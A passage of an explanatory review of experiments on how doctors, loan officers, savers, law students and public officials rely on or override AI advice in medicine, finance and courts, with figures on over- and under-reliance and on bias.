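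Doctors who assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, also left much good advice unused. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, judged 96 videos with and without an AI that highlights suspicious tissue. In 165 cases, nearly 16%, the AI was right and the endoscopist's final answer was wrong. In most of these, the endoscopist had made the mistake without the AI and did not correct it. In 11, the endoscopist had been right and the AI gave the same answer, but the endoscopist then changed to a wrong one.

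Roser and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to algorithm aversion, but their data do not establish that examiners rejected a machine's advice out of dislike. Some may have overlooked the highlighting or been unsure what it meant. The highlighting was steady in 82.2% of the changes that corrected a mistake and in only 37.5% of those that introduced one, so some examiners may have had good reason to ignore a flickering signal. In interviews, examiners often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

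In the 1,034 decisions that Roser and colleagues tabulate, accepting every AI answer would have corrected 165 of the examiners' mistakes and introduced 55. The net gain of 110 correct decisions, or about 11 percentage points, is nearly twice the six points the examiners gained by using the AI as they saw fit. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have led to about 16% more correct judgments, but their estimate leaves out the 55 cases in which the examiner was right and the AI was wrong.

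Physicians can also fail to benefit from an AI because they never obtain its best answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through difficult written cases and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, or asked poor questions and received poor answers. Goh and colleagues did not measure which of these happened, and training physicians to trust the model more would help only in the first case.

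### A study in which clinicians mostly accepted the AI's answer

Ear specialists and trainees in Seoul behaved quite differently from the dermatologists. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians each diagnosed 100 eardrum images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's answer beside each image. The AI got the main diagnosis right on 95 of the 100 images. The clinician's original diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these disagreements, and 95.9% of the answers they accepted were right. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time.

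Junior residents improved from 54.4% to 86.6%, senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8%, and professors from 78.7% to 89.7%. The professors accepted the AI's answer least often, in 65.8% of disagreements, and their final score was lower than the senior residents'. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right 42.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for junior residents, but they would still have done better by accepting more of the advice. There were only three professors, so this comparison is weak.

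Some answers changed between the two sessions for reasons other than the AI, since people's judgments vary from day to day. In 33 assessments, the clinician was right at first but gave a wrong answer three months later, even though the AI agreed with the original answer. Every clinician also worked without the AI first, so practice or memory may explain some of the improvement. Yi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

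### Trust that fell without a change in reliance

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians in which participants' stated trust in AI recommendations did not match their actual reliance on them. Each participant read one of two series of 21 short written cases. Each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. They then learned whether it had been correct, and gained or lost points accordingly.

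Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on the seven-point scale, in ratings they gave before learning the answer. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and failed to accept 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680). Choudhury and colleagues counted decisions that participants never recorded as rejections. Excluding those decisions, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

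In one of the two series, average trust fell from 5.04 on the first case to 3.21 on the last, while in the other it showed no clear trend. Participants accepted nearly the same share of the wrong advice in both, 49.5% in the series where trust fell and 50.5% in the other. There is therefore no sign that falling trust made participants less likely to accept wrong advice, although the comparison is imperfect because the series contained different cases and only one had a time limit.

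These participants could partly tell correct advice from wrong advice. They accepted 84% of the correct advice, but also 50% of the wrong advice, even though feedback had repeatedly shown them that the tool was unreliable. Overall, they made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted all the advice and 52% if they had rejected it all.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

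Three of these studies recorded the clinician's answer both with and without the AI, so their published counts allow a direct comparison.

| Study | Disagreements in which the AI was right | Disagreements in which the clinician sided with the AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues (skin) | 71% | 11% | 10% | 86% |
| Roser and colleagues (gullet) | 77% | 34% | 36% | 71% |
| Yi and colleagues (ear) | 76% to 90% | 79% | at least 84% | about 70% |

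In all three studies, the AI was right in at least 70% of its disagreements with clinicians, so accepting its answer was the better default. Yet the dermatologists sided with it in 11% of disagreements and the ear clinicians in 79%. The quality of the advice differed too little to explain this gap. Clinicians' resistance to wrong advice varied much less, with an RSR between about 70% and 86%.

The timing of the clinician's own answer is a more promising explanation. The dermatologists had just given their answers, and their own slider was still visible when the AI's appeared. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to what they have said in this situation. The ear clinicians had given their answers three months earlier and probably remembered few of them. In the trial in Pakistan, the mammography experiment and the nurse pilot, participants could see the advice before recording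 their own answer, and many followed it when it was wrong. No study here varied only the timing, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results better than any claim that doctors as a group trust AI too much or too little.

Specialty also matters. Dermatologists assessing skin lesions are working in their own field, whereas many of the nurses were judging diagnoses they would not normally make. Choudhury and colleagues offer this as one reason their results differ from those of the dermatology study. However, confidence in one's own field is not always justified. The dermatologists were right in 64% of cases and knew that the AI was right in about 80%. The ear trainees had a clearer reason to defer, because their accuracy was much further below the AI's.

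Experience seems to affect how much advice clinicians accept more than how well they tell good advice from bad. The more experienced dermatologists had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, meaning they accepted less advice, both good and bad. The four Barrett's experts corrected 28% of their mistakes when the AI was right, compared with 38% for the other examiners. Accepting less advice helps experienced clinicians when the advice is wrong, as in the mammography experiment, and hurts them when it is right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training strongly protected against automation bias, but the sample was too small to measure how much.

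Advice also differs in how hard it is to check. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but checking a diagnosis that a language model proposes in fluent prose may take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has improved detection in screening trials but did little for open-ended diagnosis in the GPT-4 trial. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

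Difficulty of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the dermatologists saw only a position on a slider, which gave them nothing to inspect, and they mostly ignored it. Perhaps people who cannot check advice fall back on the answer they already have, which is their own if they have just answered and the AI's if they have not. The same uncheckable advice could then produce under-reliance in one experiment and over-reliance in another.

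The share of wrong advice also varied widely. It was 5% in the ear study (where the AI made its own mistakes), 21% in the dermatology study, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment, 50% for the group with planted errors in Pakistan, and 52% in the nurse pilot. A person who notices that half of the advice is wrong should become more selective about following it. The nurses and physicians in the pilot could see this from the feedback they received, whereas readers in the mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged them to expect more correct ones.

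### What planted errors and written cases leave out

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to an error, but provide little information about how often they will meet one in practice. The inexperienced mammography readers were about 62% accurate overall when 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If they responded the same way when only 5% were wrong, their accuracy would be about 77%. They might respond differently, though, because people who seldom find an error may check less.

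Planted errors also occur on different cases from real ones. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images the AI would get wrong. A real system tends to fail on cases that doctors also find difficult, so some doctors who seem to follow its wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake unaided.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. They list the assistant's maker among their affiliations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. The assistant listened to every consultation, displaying its suggestions in 140 and keeping them hidden in the other 120. The researchers did not plant any errors in the suggestions, but the main suggestion was wrong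 in 98 consultations.

Doctors' first diagnoses matched the wrong suggestion in 56.9% of cases when they could see it and in 40.4% when they could not. Without the cases where the suggestion was hidden, all of the 56.9% would have looked like over-reliance, although most of those doctors would probably have made the same mistake alone. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the results are compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal.

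The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Most of the benefit came on the hardest cases, and on the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had done badly on it. Chance will have affected some of those results, which makes the assistant look better on "hard" cases and worse on "easy" ones than it was.

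Even a spoken simulation leaves out much of what protects patients or puts them at risk. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can order a test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week. Most of these experiments allowed none of this, so they may overstate how many errors would reach a patient. On the other hand, participants knew researchers were watching them and had few cases to consider, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift. Nobody could be harmed or sued, though, which may have made them less careful. The ear clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, with or without the AI, although they had a minute.

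The mix of cases was artificial too. Yi and colleagues left out healthy ears, and more than half of the Barrett's videos showed abnormal growth, whereas most patients under surveillance have none. An AI that is right in 95% of such cases may be right more or less often in a clinic, which would change how much clinicians should rely on it. Only records of systems in everyday use, such as those from clinics in Kenya, can show how often clinicians receive wrong advice and what happens next.

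Forcing clinicians to either accept or reject advice also obscures how they often use it. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research on intensive care, in which clinicians adopted part of an AI's treatment recommendation, rejected another part, or waited before acting. A doctor who prescribes the suggested drug at half the suggested dose has neither accepted nor rejected the advice, and none of the measures in these experiments would capture this.

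## Experiments in lending and investment advice

Researchers have run experiments with two groups who must decide how far to trust an AI's financial judgement. Loan officers and bankers use it to make decisions about other people, as doctors do, while savers and investors receive advice about their own money. The AI systems in these experiments gave advice but did not move money themselves.

### Why "correct" is harder to define than in diagnosis

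A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan, which Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, describe as the selective labels problem. Researchers who test doctors usually don't have this problem, because they know whether the lesion in the picture was cancer.

Suppose a loan officer and an AI disagree about 100 applicants. The officer approves 50 whom the AI would have refused and refuses 50 whom the AI would have approved. The lender eventually learns who was right about the first group, but not the second, because no loan was made. It therefore cannot calculate RAIR or RSR from its own records, or tell a prudent officer from one who turns away good customers. The default rate does not distinguish them either, because a lender can bring it close to zero by refusing nearly everyone. Researchers can avoid the missing outcomes by asking participants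 to judge old applications that a lender approved, but this leaves out everyone the lender refused.

Even knowing whether a borrower repaid may not show whether the lending decision was right, because a bad loan usually loses more than a good one earns. If a loan earns 200 when the borrower repays and loses 5,000 when the borrower defaults, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 96%. Refusing these applicants makes sense for the lender even though many of them would have repaid.

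Investment returns are even noisier. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a South Korean pension experiment with two AI-recommended portfolios whose expected returns differed by 3.1 percentage points a year. Under the paper's simulation assumptions, the lower-return portfolio would still do better in about 35% of single years. It was also much less volatile, so a cautious saver could reasonably prefer it regardless of how the two later performed. An experimenter therefore has to decide what the investor wants before scoring the choice.

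### Loan evaluators who improved on an algorithm

*The Power of Disagreement* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Evaluators first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

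The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, on both correct approvals and correct refusals, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of Lu's research. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

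The evaluators outperformed an accurate algorithm, so they must have overridden it rarely. This means they probably gave up many of their own first answers, unlike the dermatologists Küper and colleagues tested, who also answered first. Professionals therefore don't always stick to an answer they have just given, which weakens the idea that timing alone explains the conflicting results among doctors.

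Evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree if the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, as it would if it recommended refusing an applicant but listed a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. Showing the algorithm's reasons helped when evaluators had a lot of information but did harm when they had little, perhaps because they then had nothing to check the reasons against.

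W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) describes Lu and Zhang's related field experiment at a microlending platform in China. Evaluators saw either 12 common items, such as income and payment history, or those plus another 60, including shopping habits and how often the applicant visited malls or hospitals. The default rate had been nearly 12.8% before the platform introduced AI. It was 10.6% when people decided alone with the longer list, 5.2% when the AI decided alone with that list, and 3.1% when people had the list, the AI's recommendation and an explanation. People improved on the AI's own performance only when they had both the longer list and the explanation.

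These rates cover only the loans that the platform granted, so they could also have fallen because evaluators refused more people. Lu's account of *The Power of Disagreement* provides some evidence against this explanation. In that experiment, collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, and Lu says the gains did not come from a change in overall approval standards. In the experiment with Zhang, the AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, as a sign of creditworthiness, and people's second thoughts reduced the resulting gap between men and women.

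### Loan specialists with nothing to add

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested what happens when a professional has no information that the AI lacks. In October and early November 2024, they asked 149 US loan specialists, averaging 12 years' experience, to judge 50 applications each. The applications were simplified versions of real ones to the lender Home Credit, which had approved them all and knew whether the borrowers had repaid on time. Specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision. They always saw the application. In some rounds they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and in others they learned only whether that estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

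| What the specialist saw, or the rule applied | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's exact estimate | 70% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |
| Approve everyone | 66% |
| Always follow the AI | 82% |

Specialists working alone did little better than someone who approved every application. Seeing the AI's exact estimate raised their accuracy by two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Always following the AI would have raised it by 14 points. The specialists fell 12 points short of that, so they must have gone against the AI in at least 12% of cases. This is under-reliance by the acceptance rule as well as in hindsight, because the specialists' own reading of the application did not help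 to predict repayment once the AI's estimate was available.

Most of the specialists' mistakes came from how they estimated the chance of repayment, rather than from caution carried over from their jobs. At work, lending to someone who defaults costs far more than refusing someone who would have repaid, but in the experiment both mistakes cost the same. The specialists had adapted to this. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked each of them to estimate the chance of repayment, and most approved applicants when their own estimate was above 50% and refused them when it was below.

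The message about the 50% threshold gave less information than the exact estimate but led to better decisions. A specialist who gives the AI too little weight may refuse an applicant with an estimate of 55% because that seems close to chance. If she learns only that the estimate is above 50%, she can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90% and is more likely to approve. The threshold has to be in the right place, since messages about 30% and 70% worked no better than no AI at all.

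Male and female specialists did about equally well alone, but the men gained nearly four times as much from the AI, apparently because they were more willing to rely on it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones. When offered a choice at the end, 69 people chose the exact estimate, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that a threshold tailored to each specialist would add another 2.5 percentage points. They registered a second experiment to test this, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), and planned to include 200 to 300 participants. The registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, contains no results.

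An earlier field experiment suggests that professional judgement helps when it draws on information the AI cannot find. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit and used an AI's risk scores and recommended credit limits. A random half of the companies got a slider for adjusting the AI's recommendation to reflect their own expertise and private information. Credit risk improved more in this half, but only among private borrowers with no public financial statements or social media accounts. With other borrowers, the AI could apparently find most of what the lender knew. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed loan records and also linked the value that loan officers add to the information they collect themselves.

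An override can also serve a goal that the AI's score leaves out. When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk than the others, but their future sales orders grew more. Their overrides look like errors if judged only by late payment, but the suppliers may have accepted the extra risk to win business.

### When pay discourages people from asking why

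People may also reject a recommendation because they object to its basis, even if they believe the forecast. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. The study recruited 2,512 participants online, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Each considered two real $10,000 loans and approved one or both, according to Chan's trial registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). Participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers.

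A participant who overrides the AI to avoid penalising a borrower for her race or sex is giving up some profit for fairness, not misjudging repayment. US fair-lending law may require a real lender to do the same. The usual definition of under-reliance would include some of these overrides, because the AI's forecast may have been accurate. An experiment that scores only profit or repayment cannot distinguish them from overrides caused by distrust of the AI.

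Participants sought different information depending on how they were paid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 depending on repayment. Before deciding, they could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and the explanation for it. Those whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the prediction but avoided the explanation. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since someone who never learns that a recommendation is based on race can follow it with a clear conscience.

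A wish to save time is unlikely to explain why participants avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, and neither change would have made them much quicker to read. In a separate experiment, participants also undervalued explanations by mistake, even when these would have complemented their private information and improved their accuracy. The participants were not professional loan officers and had at most a dollar at stake, so the results show that incentives can lead people to avoid explanations, but not how common this is in banks.

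### How far savers follow AI advice

Customers can also follow advice only in part, and Choi and colleagues designed their pension experiment to measure how closely participants followed it. They recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions depend on their own investment choices. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could then revise their own. Participants received a small bonus based on their final portfolio's simulated performance.

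In spring 2024, the researchers had generated two recommendations from the same product information. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into products graded high or very high risk, while GPT-4o recommended 20%. Participants saw one of the two at random, without learning which model had produced it. Half of them also saw a short paragraph explaining the reasoning.

To measure the influence of the advice, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. For a portfolio *p*, with *C* the cautious recommendation and *A* the aggressive one, each written as a list of 11 percentages, its position is

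(*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|²

On this scale, the cautious recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. The two groups' average positions would be about the same if participants ignored the advice and one unit apart if everyone copied it. After adjustment for starting portfolios, they were 0.368 apart (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433), so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to people's final portfolios.

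This average combines people who ignored the advice with people who partly followed it. After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio. Among those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they went about halfway. Across all participants, the average move was 41% of the way when the recommendation came with written reasons and 32% when it did not. This gap is small enough to be chance, though the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect.

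It is hard to say whether 37% is too much or too little. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratio, which measures the return above that of a safe investment for each unit of volatility. Of the two recommended portfolios, the cautious one has the higher ratio if the products' returns are assumed to be unrelated, but the aggressive one does if they are assumed to be modestly correlated.

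After making their choices, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this changed their portfolios as much as other participants did, but moved less towards the AI's recommendation. They may have followed the AI less because they overrated their own choice, or they may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify what they had done.

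The risk that savers took also depended partly on which model's answer they saw. Answers from the same model varied as well. When the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o gave its most common one only 16 times. A saver who asks once cannot see this variation, but would need to know about it to match their trust to the quality of the advice.

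### Trust that follows style instead of quality

In some experiments, customers' trust depended on things that had little to do with the quality of the advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) brought 64 people into a laboratory to talk to advisers built on a language model. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted steady dividends. The adviser first asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed several companies one at a time. Participants rated each company as an investment.

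Using invented investors allowed the researchers to define a good choice. A financial expert scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three preferences it met, and the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's. The drawback is that participants were pursuing someone else's goals and risked none of their own savings.

Some participants compared two advisers with different personalities. One was outgoing, agreeable and open, while the other was reserved, conscientious and more anxious. People reported more satisfaction with the outgoing adviser and more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The advisers differed in five traits at once, so the experiment does not show that extroversion itself caused these ratings. It also measured trust only with questionnaires.

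Advisers that recorded an investor's preferences wrongly helped little and sometimes steered people towards unsuitable companies. The participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice, which suggests that they would often have missed these errors. The errors could be even harder to notice in ordinary use, because an investor who is unsure what she wants has no written profile to check the adviser's questions against.

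Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 US adults advice on financial decisions, with the same recommendation written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community. They separately varied whether a label named the source correctly, named it wrongly or was missing. Style affected how participants judged the message and its safety more than the label did, and participants still preferred the planner's style when they saw no labels. An AI can copy that style without having a planner's training or legal duties.

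People who said they trusted the advice were much more likely to say they would feel comfortable following it. This is compatible with the weak link between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens found. Kapadia and colleagues asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and people who had just said they trusted the advice may have wanted to answer the next question consistently.

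### Advice with a banker's final say

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) observed decisions as well as attitudes in a field experiment at a large German savings bank. They built a model that gave advice on investing in personal loans, then showed its output to the bank's own advisers, who had the final say over the advice customers would receive. The advisers made significant changes, but the average quality of their advice was no worse than that of the AI's original advice.

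The researchers then gave customers visiting a branch money to invest. Each customer made an initial decision, received one of three kinds of advice at random, and then made a final decision. The advice was the AI's own, the version that bankers had finalised, or that same version described as coming from a banker alone.

Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had finalised it than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. Leaving out the AI's role in the banker-finalised advice made no significant difference. If customers had believed that a banker and an AI together make fewer mistakes than a banker alone, they should have followed the advice more closely when they knew that both were involved. A further online experiment found no sign that beliefs about quality explained why people followed banker-finalised advice more closely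 than AI-only advice, and suggested instead that they had more emotional trust in advice that involved a person.

In this case, the extra reliance left customers better off, so the banker's involvement reduced under-reliance on good advice. But customers relied on the advice more because a banker was involved, not because the advice had improved, and they would probably have done the same if the bankers had made it worse. Yang and colleagues say the effect can work "for better or worse".

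### How few studies measure behaviour

Research on trust in financial AI has grown quickly, but much of it does not observe what people do with advice. *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* (Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral, 2026) reports a June 2025 search of one large database that found 430 records, of which 114 dealt with trust and finance. The review sorts these into six clusters: governance, explainable AI, human-like agents, interface design, robo-advisers and technical infrastructure. Across the clusters, studies variously define trust as a reasoned belief, a feeling or a property of procedures and infrastructure, and they measure it inconsistently, so their results are hard to combine. Mirabile and colleagues call for more experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

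The count of 114 papers is a poor guide to how much is known about reliance. It includes work on regulation and system design that involves no human decisions, and Mirabile and colleagues read in full only the five most influential papers in each cluster. Their search also missed some relevant behavioural research because it required a form of the word "trust" and deliberately did not accept "reliance" or "automation bias" instead. The abstract of *The Power of Disagreement*, for example, does not contain the word, although the experiment directly measured when professionals followed an algorithm and when they overruled it.

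## Experiments with public officials and courts

Some official decisions are easier to score than loan decisions because the right answer is in the case file. US courts review millions of requests a year for default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never responded. In Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court is often the only one checking the claim. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

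### Law students reviewing default judgments

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model. For each legal requirement, it searches the filings, extracts the relevant quotes and tables, and recommends whether to mark the requirement as satisfied. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and allowed ten minutes per case. They scored 204 case reviews from each group against the majority view of three people who had examined each case beforehand.

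| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
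| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were also 26% faster. They did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but this advantage could be due to chance.

Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements in each group's reviews were defective. A reviewer who approved everything would also have scored 94% while missing every defect. The published rates imply that students working alone found about 67 defects and wrongly rejected about 144 valid requirements, while students using the assistant found about 75 and wrongly rejected about 76. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrongful rejections, which helps the companies that sue more than it helps debtors.

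The last requirement in the table is an exception. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the company asked for more than it had claimed, compared with 11 for students alone. They also made about five more wrongful rejections, so accuracy barely changed. For debtors, though, catching more of these excessive requests may have been the most valuable change in the experiment.

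Students accepted some incorrect recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Correct advice prevented more errors than incorrect advice caused, for a net reduction of about 76 errors. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. A reviewer can check a quoted date much faster than she can find it. This fits the medical experiments, which suggested that people use advice better when it is easy to verify. However, every student with the assistant saw the quotes, so the experiment cannot show that the quotes made the difference.

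Court staff may respond differently from the students because they have more experience and less time. The unassisted students also rejected many valid filings, whereas the court had rejected none of the requests the researchers sampled, including six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment. An assistant that flags defects could therefore help court staff more than it helped the students, or hurried staff could approve whatever it fails to flag. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

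### Selective adherence

Worledge and colleagues also replaced defendants' names with names that suggest different races and genders, and found that the AI's accuracy hardly changed. This tested the software but not the officials using it, who could still believe equally good advice more readily about some people than others.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for people adopting an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. It differs from general over-reliance, in which an official accepts wrong advice regardless of whom it concerns. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts failure for 100 minority applicants and 100 majority applicants. One official accepts 70 of the predictions about minority applicants and 30 of those about majority applicants, while a colleague accepts 50 of each. Both have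 an over-reliance rate of 50%, but 70 of the first official's 100 mistakes affect minority applicants, compared with 50 of the colleague's.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In two experiments with members of the public, they found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm, although participants may have relied too much on both sources. One of these experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

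The result did not replicate in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to the danger. This is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal. Officials may differ from the public for other reasons, or the earlier result may have been a fluke.

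Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who behave like this can catch an AI's mistakes, but they will seldom follow a correct recommendation that contradicts their intuition.

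To demonstrate selective adherence, researchers have to show that officers give advice more weight when it fits a prejudice. An officer who gives all of the AI's advice the same moderate weight will still follow it more often when it confirms her own view, because she already favours that decision, so a higher rate of agreement is not enough evidence.

### Whether human oversight prevents discrimination

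European law relies partly on human overseers to catch discriminatory AI, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, rather than public officials. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants, for either a job or a loan, and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

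About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair AI.

Neither AI had much influence. When an AI rated one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The advice still changed which applicants were at a disadvantage. Participants working alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce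 bias by nationality.

Participants had stated beforehand whether they preferred men or women, and Germans or Italians. These preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. If people had given the AI more weight when it agreed with their prejudices, the preferences should have had a larger effect in the groups that had an AI. The experiment therefore gives little support to selective adherence, but it does show that overseers add their own biases to the AI's recommendations.

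In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own and that organisations should also monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

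### Risk scores in real bail decisions

Two randomised trials tested how judges use a score in real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment for a random selection of cases. This tool, which is far simpler than a language model, applies a fixed formula to the defendant's age and criminal history, then recommends release or bail.

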